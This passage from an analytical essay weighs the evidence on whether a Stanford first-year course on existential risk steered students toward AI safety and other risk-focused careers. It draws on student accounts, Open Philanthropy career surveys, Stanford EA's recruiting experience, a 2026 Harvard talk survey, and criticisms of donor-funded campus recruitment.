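About 200 first-years enrolled in the class in 2019 and 2020, but that figure doesn't measure how many were recruited. Recruitment could mean becoming interested in AI or pandemics through the class, joining SERI or Stanford EA, or taking a job years later working on one of these risks. Each of these groups is presumably smaller than the one before, and there is less evidence about it. Nobody appears to have published a count of former students who work on AI safety or any other existential risk.

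### What is known about individual students

Vinjai Vale, who took the course in his first year, gave the clearest statement that it changed a student's interests. As a sophomore in 2020, he told Stanford News that it had led to his interest in the technical and regulatory problems of AI. Rashid Al-Abri, a student from Oman, planned to keep learning about such threats to help find solutions. Stanford News is the university's own news service, so it had good reason to pick enthusiastic students.

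Zixian Ma, the student who researched extinction caused by misaligned AI, is a weaker case. Ma spent most of a quarter on the problem but may have chosen it because of an existing interest. Edwards had noticed that some students were already preoccupied with superhuman AI. The Stanford Daily listed both Ma and Vale in the class of 2022. The two articles appeared about two years before the students were due to graduate, so they don't show what work either went on to do.

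At least two students went from the course to SERI, since The Stanford Daily reported that SERI's first 20 or so undergraduates included course "alumni", in the plural. Even if all 20 had taken the class, they would have been only a tenth of its 200 students, and the true share was probably well below that because some members came from Stanford EA. Amy Dunphy, a student involved with SERI, told the newspaper that the aim was a community of people who approached the problem from different angles and enjoyed each other's company.

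The named examples of careers come from Stanford EA. Stanford EA lists Felipe Calero Forero, who graduated in 2023, as a former AI policy researcher at the research organisations GovAI and RAND. It is unclear whether Calero Forero took the course.

Gabriel Mukobi, who helped start Stanford AI Alignment in 2022, has the best-documented route into AI safety at Stanford. He told the Washington Post, in the 2023 story reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News, that when he first heard the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, he found it hard to believe and was more concerned about animal welfare. He then joined Stanford EA, and by 2022 the progress of AI had made the warnings seem prescient to him. He did not describe the class as part of this change.

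### What surveys of the field found

Open Philanthropy has twice surveyed people in the field about what led them there. The first survey, in autumn 2020, had 217 respondents, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-term future. The foundation had invited people it thought likely to have especially valuable careers.

About 4 per cent of respondents had first come across effective altruism or related ideas in a school or university class. Open Philanthropy reported that these were all philosophy classes except one in computer science, so none seems to have been Luby and Edwards's. The foundation did not name the course or SERI among the strongest influences on respondents' careers, but it published only the top ten on each measure.

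The survey came too early to be a fair test of the course. The median respondent had first heard of these ideas in 2015, and Eli Rose, who carried out the survey, thought most of the influences it recorded dated from 2015 to 2018. The course's first students were just starting their third year of college when the survey went out. Rose also warned that the results were mainly about success stories and included very little about people who started towards this kind of work and then left.

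Student groups did much better. Respondents mentioned 66 local groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard got 44 per cent of the credit. Their share rose to 53 per cent when Open Philanthropy gave more weight to people whose careers it considered more valuable. But a fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Jeyapragasan has also recalled that Stanford EA gained no new committed members for a few years before 2019. Stanford's share of the credit may therefore have been small, or come largely from people who joined earlier.

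The second survey, in 2023, was a better test, because students from the 2019 class who finished on time had graduated by then. Its 329 respondents, who included staff at AI companies, were asked to name their top four influences without prompting. Asya, who works on the team that funds this kind of recruitment at the foundation (now called Coefficient Giving), lists the most common answers in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. A quarter of respondents named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. Six people, or about 2 per cent, named SERI MATS. Neither the course nor SERI itself is on the list. The least common answers listed had five mentions each, so probably fewer than five people, if any, named the course.

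That is weak evidence against a large effect. Most of the course's students were still in college or had just left. Someone who took the class and then spent three years in Stanford EA might also have named the group and forgotten the class.

People are also not very reliable judges of what influenced them. Open Philanthropy looked closely at 50 respondents' answers in the 2020 survey. About a fifth of them had named an organisation, book or group among their top influences but later picked a different one over it when choosing from a list. Vale's account of his own interest deserves some of the same caution.

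Asya also collected eight people's stories of how they entered the field. The summaries mention friends, books, reading groups, retreats and fellowships, but no course taken for credit. One of the eight, Aric, knew the leaders of Stanford EA but never had time to get involved. They later invited him to help with community-building at MIT, and he now makes videos for 80,000 Hours. Asya chose these stories to argue for more work of this kind, so they are not a fair sample, but they show that a personal invitation can matter a lot.

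### Ten people at Stanford EA

Jeyapragasan roughly estimated in 2021 that about ten people at Stanford EA had gone from knowing little about effective altruism to being dedicated to careers guided by it, and that at least five others who were already dedicated had gained contacts, knowledge or motivation. Not all of these careers were about existential risk, since some core members had started a project on alternatives to meat. Plans also change, and Jeyapragasan himself now works on strengthening democracy at the company Civitech, according to Stanford EA.

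Jeyapragasan had learned to recruit by trial and error. Stanford EA first ran its introductory programme as a single weekly discussion for 15 to 20 people. Despite catered food every week, only one participant got more involved afterwards, which he attributed largely to a friendship with one of the organisers. He then switched to groups with two to five participants for each organiser. More people turned up and did the reading, and they made friends with the organisers. After that, five to ten Stanford participants regularly expressed interest in doing more, and one to three people a quarter became highly engaged organisers. He credited the small groups and one-to-one conversations, and didn't discuss the course.

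The class's discussion sections had about fourteen students each, close to the size that worked badly for Stanford EA, but the two are only loosely comparable. Jeyapragasan had tried only one large group, and he and his team were gaining experience when they switched to small ones. Students in the class also had grades as a reason to attend and do the reading, unlike members of a voluntary group. The class's teaching fellows had no duty to recruit anyone.

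Even the disappointing large group had a recruitment rate of 5 to 7 per cent, which in a class of 200 would produce 10 to 13 committed people. The real rate for the class was probably lower, because people who sign up for an introduction to effective altruism are already curious about it, while first-years had a requirement to fill. Jeyapragasan's experience is better evidence about what has to happen after someone becomes interested. Friendships and follow-up conversations seem to matter a great deal, and SERI and Stanford EA offered many more of them than a lecture course does.

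### A worked example

As an illustration, not an estimate, if all ten of the people Jeyapragasan counted had come through the class, they would be 5 per cent of the roughly 200 students who enrolled in 2019 and 2020. If only two had, the share would be 1 per cent.

The number of students who would not have been recruited without the course would be smaller still, because some students take it when they already worry about human extinction. Jeyapragasan guessed that perhaps half of Stanford EA's most committed members would have ended up committed to effective altruism anyway. If the same were true of the course's recruits, the course would account for five recruits out of ten, or one out of two.

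Overlap with Stanford EA reduces the number again. If three of the remaining five students would have joined the group and changed careers without taking the class, then only two people, or 1 per cent of the course's students, changed careers because of it. If the estimate started with two recruits instead of ten, the result could easily be zero.

Some students may also have needed both the class and the group. For example, a student might have gone to a Stanford EA meeting in the autumn only because they heard Luby lecture on engineered pandemics in the spring. It would be fair to credit both the class and the group with recruiting that student, but adding their totals together would count the student twice.

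The course could also have recruited more than ten students. Some may have gone into biosecurity or arms control without joining Stanford EA, and Jeyapragasan would have had no reason to count them.

### Why careers are hard to measure

Founders Pledge recommended SERI to donors around 2021, partly because SERI could create a "talent pipeline" of people working on existential risk. Founders Pledge thought SERI could plausibly persuade students to devote all or part of their careers to these problems, and that some might become leading scholars or policymakers. It also hoped success at Stanford would encourage other top universities to start similar initiatives.

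Founders Pledge admitted the effects would be slow, diffuse and hard to measure. An undergraduate who became interested through SERI might not be able to do much good for many years, and SERI might be only one of many influences on that person's career. Founders Pledge cited no survey of the course's former students. It also disclosed that Open Philanthropy, whose research it had relied on, had given it several unrelated grants.

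Students from the 2019 class who graduated on time have been out of college for about four years, so a survey could now find out at least what jobs they have.

Changes in belief are much quicker to measure. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote on the danger of superhuman AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department questioned him and raised counterarguments for another 35 before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the event.

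Both surveys asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer, taken as the midpoint of the range people chose, rose from about 50 per cent to about 70 per cent. The average rose by only about six percentage points, and 61 per cent of respondents didn't change their answers. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

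The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 per cent in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. Self-selection probably explains much of that gap, though two more years of AI progress may explain some of it. Agreement rose by only three points after the talk. Kestin and Soares also noted that people might have felt some pressure to give higher estimates after hearing the case for them.

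A similar survey of Luby's class could show whether ten weeks of lectures change what first-years believe, and would be more useful for this than the Harvard survey, which included only four undergraduates. But beliefs predict careers poorly. In a 2023 poll, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the same statement about AI and extinction, and very few of them went to work on the problem. Measuring recruitment would require following the students for years and comparing them with similar students who had taken a different class.

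### Objections to recruiting on campus

Some critics think this kind of recruitment is harmful even when it works. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars developing talent to work against the danger of rogue AI. Open Philanthropy's university fellowship could pay an undergraduate group leader as much as $80,000 a year. It also offered $14,500 for health insurance and could cover the group's expenses up to a limit of $100,000. With spending on that scale, a few wealthy donors can influence which dangers talented students consider urgent.

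Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesperson, replied that these risks had received too little attention, partly because people considered them speculative. He compared the work to the foundation's funding for pandemic preparedness, which had also seemed theoretical before COVID-19. This is a reasonable defence of paying for the research, but it doesn't address the effect on students, who may find it harder to question an idea when their income depends on it.

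On Timnit Gebru's objection about present harms, Levine agreed that problems such as algorithmic racism deserve a robust response, and argued that they share a root cause with the speculative risks. Even if they do, people have only one career at a time, so recruiting someone to work on one problem can mean losing them from another. Mukobi's interests, for example, moved from animal welfare to AI.

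Edwards's complaint about forums that bypass expert review bears on where students get their ideas. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at Princeton, told the Post that the movement had influenced AI culture through social structures built around swapping ideas. The newspaper reported that student leaders had a glut of resources from donor-funded organisations, including a curriculum developed by an OpenAI employee. Mukobi's announcement of Stanford AI Alignment gave the critics some support. He wrote that the group would "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect its reputation. Those professors might have been best able to tell students where the arguments were weak.

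By mid-2023, 100 students had completed the discussions held by Mukobi's group, about as many as took Luby and Edwards's class in a year. Mukobi told the Post that he understood why some people found the movement cultish. He was encouraged by the growing agreement that the risks were worth exploring, and wanted Stanford to become a centre for AI safety research.

These objections apply much less to the class, which began before Open Philanthropy's first grant and had two teachers, one of whom openly doubted that AI could take over. They apply more to SERI, which got nearly all its early money from the foundation and, according to the Post, sponsored a student AI safety club.

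In 2021, Jeyapragasan suggested judging a student group by how many highly engaged members it had who were planning careers around doing the most good. But a year later, he told 80,000 Hours that he had tried to turn Stanford EA into a "factory of impact", and had put so much effort into outreach and large introductory programmes that he somewhat neglected the people who were already most involved. He also agreed with much of a recent criticism that groups can slip into salesmanship when they count converts, which puts off thoughtful people.

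He now thought most of the progress would probably come from people who focused on a problem and thought rigorously about how to solve it. If so, who the course recruited and what they went on to do matter more than whether it recruited two people or ten.
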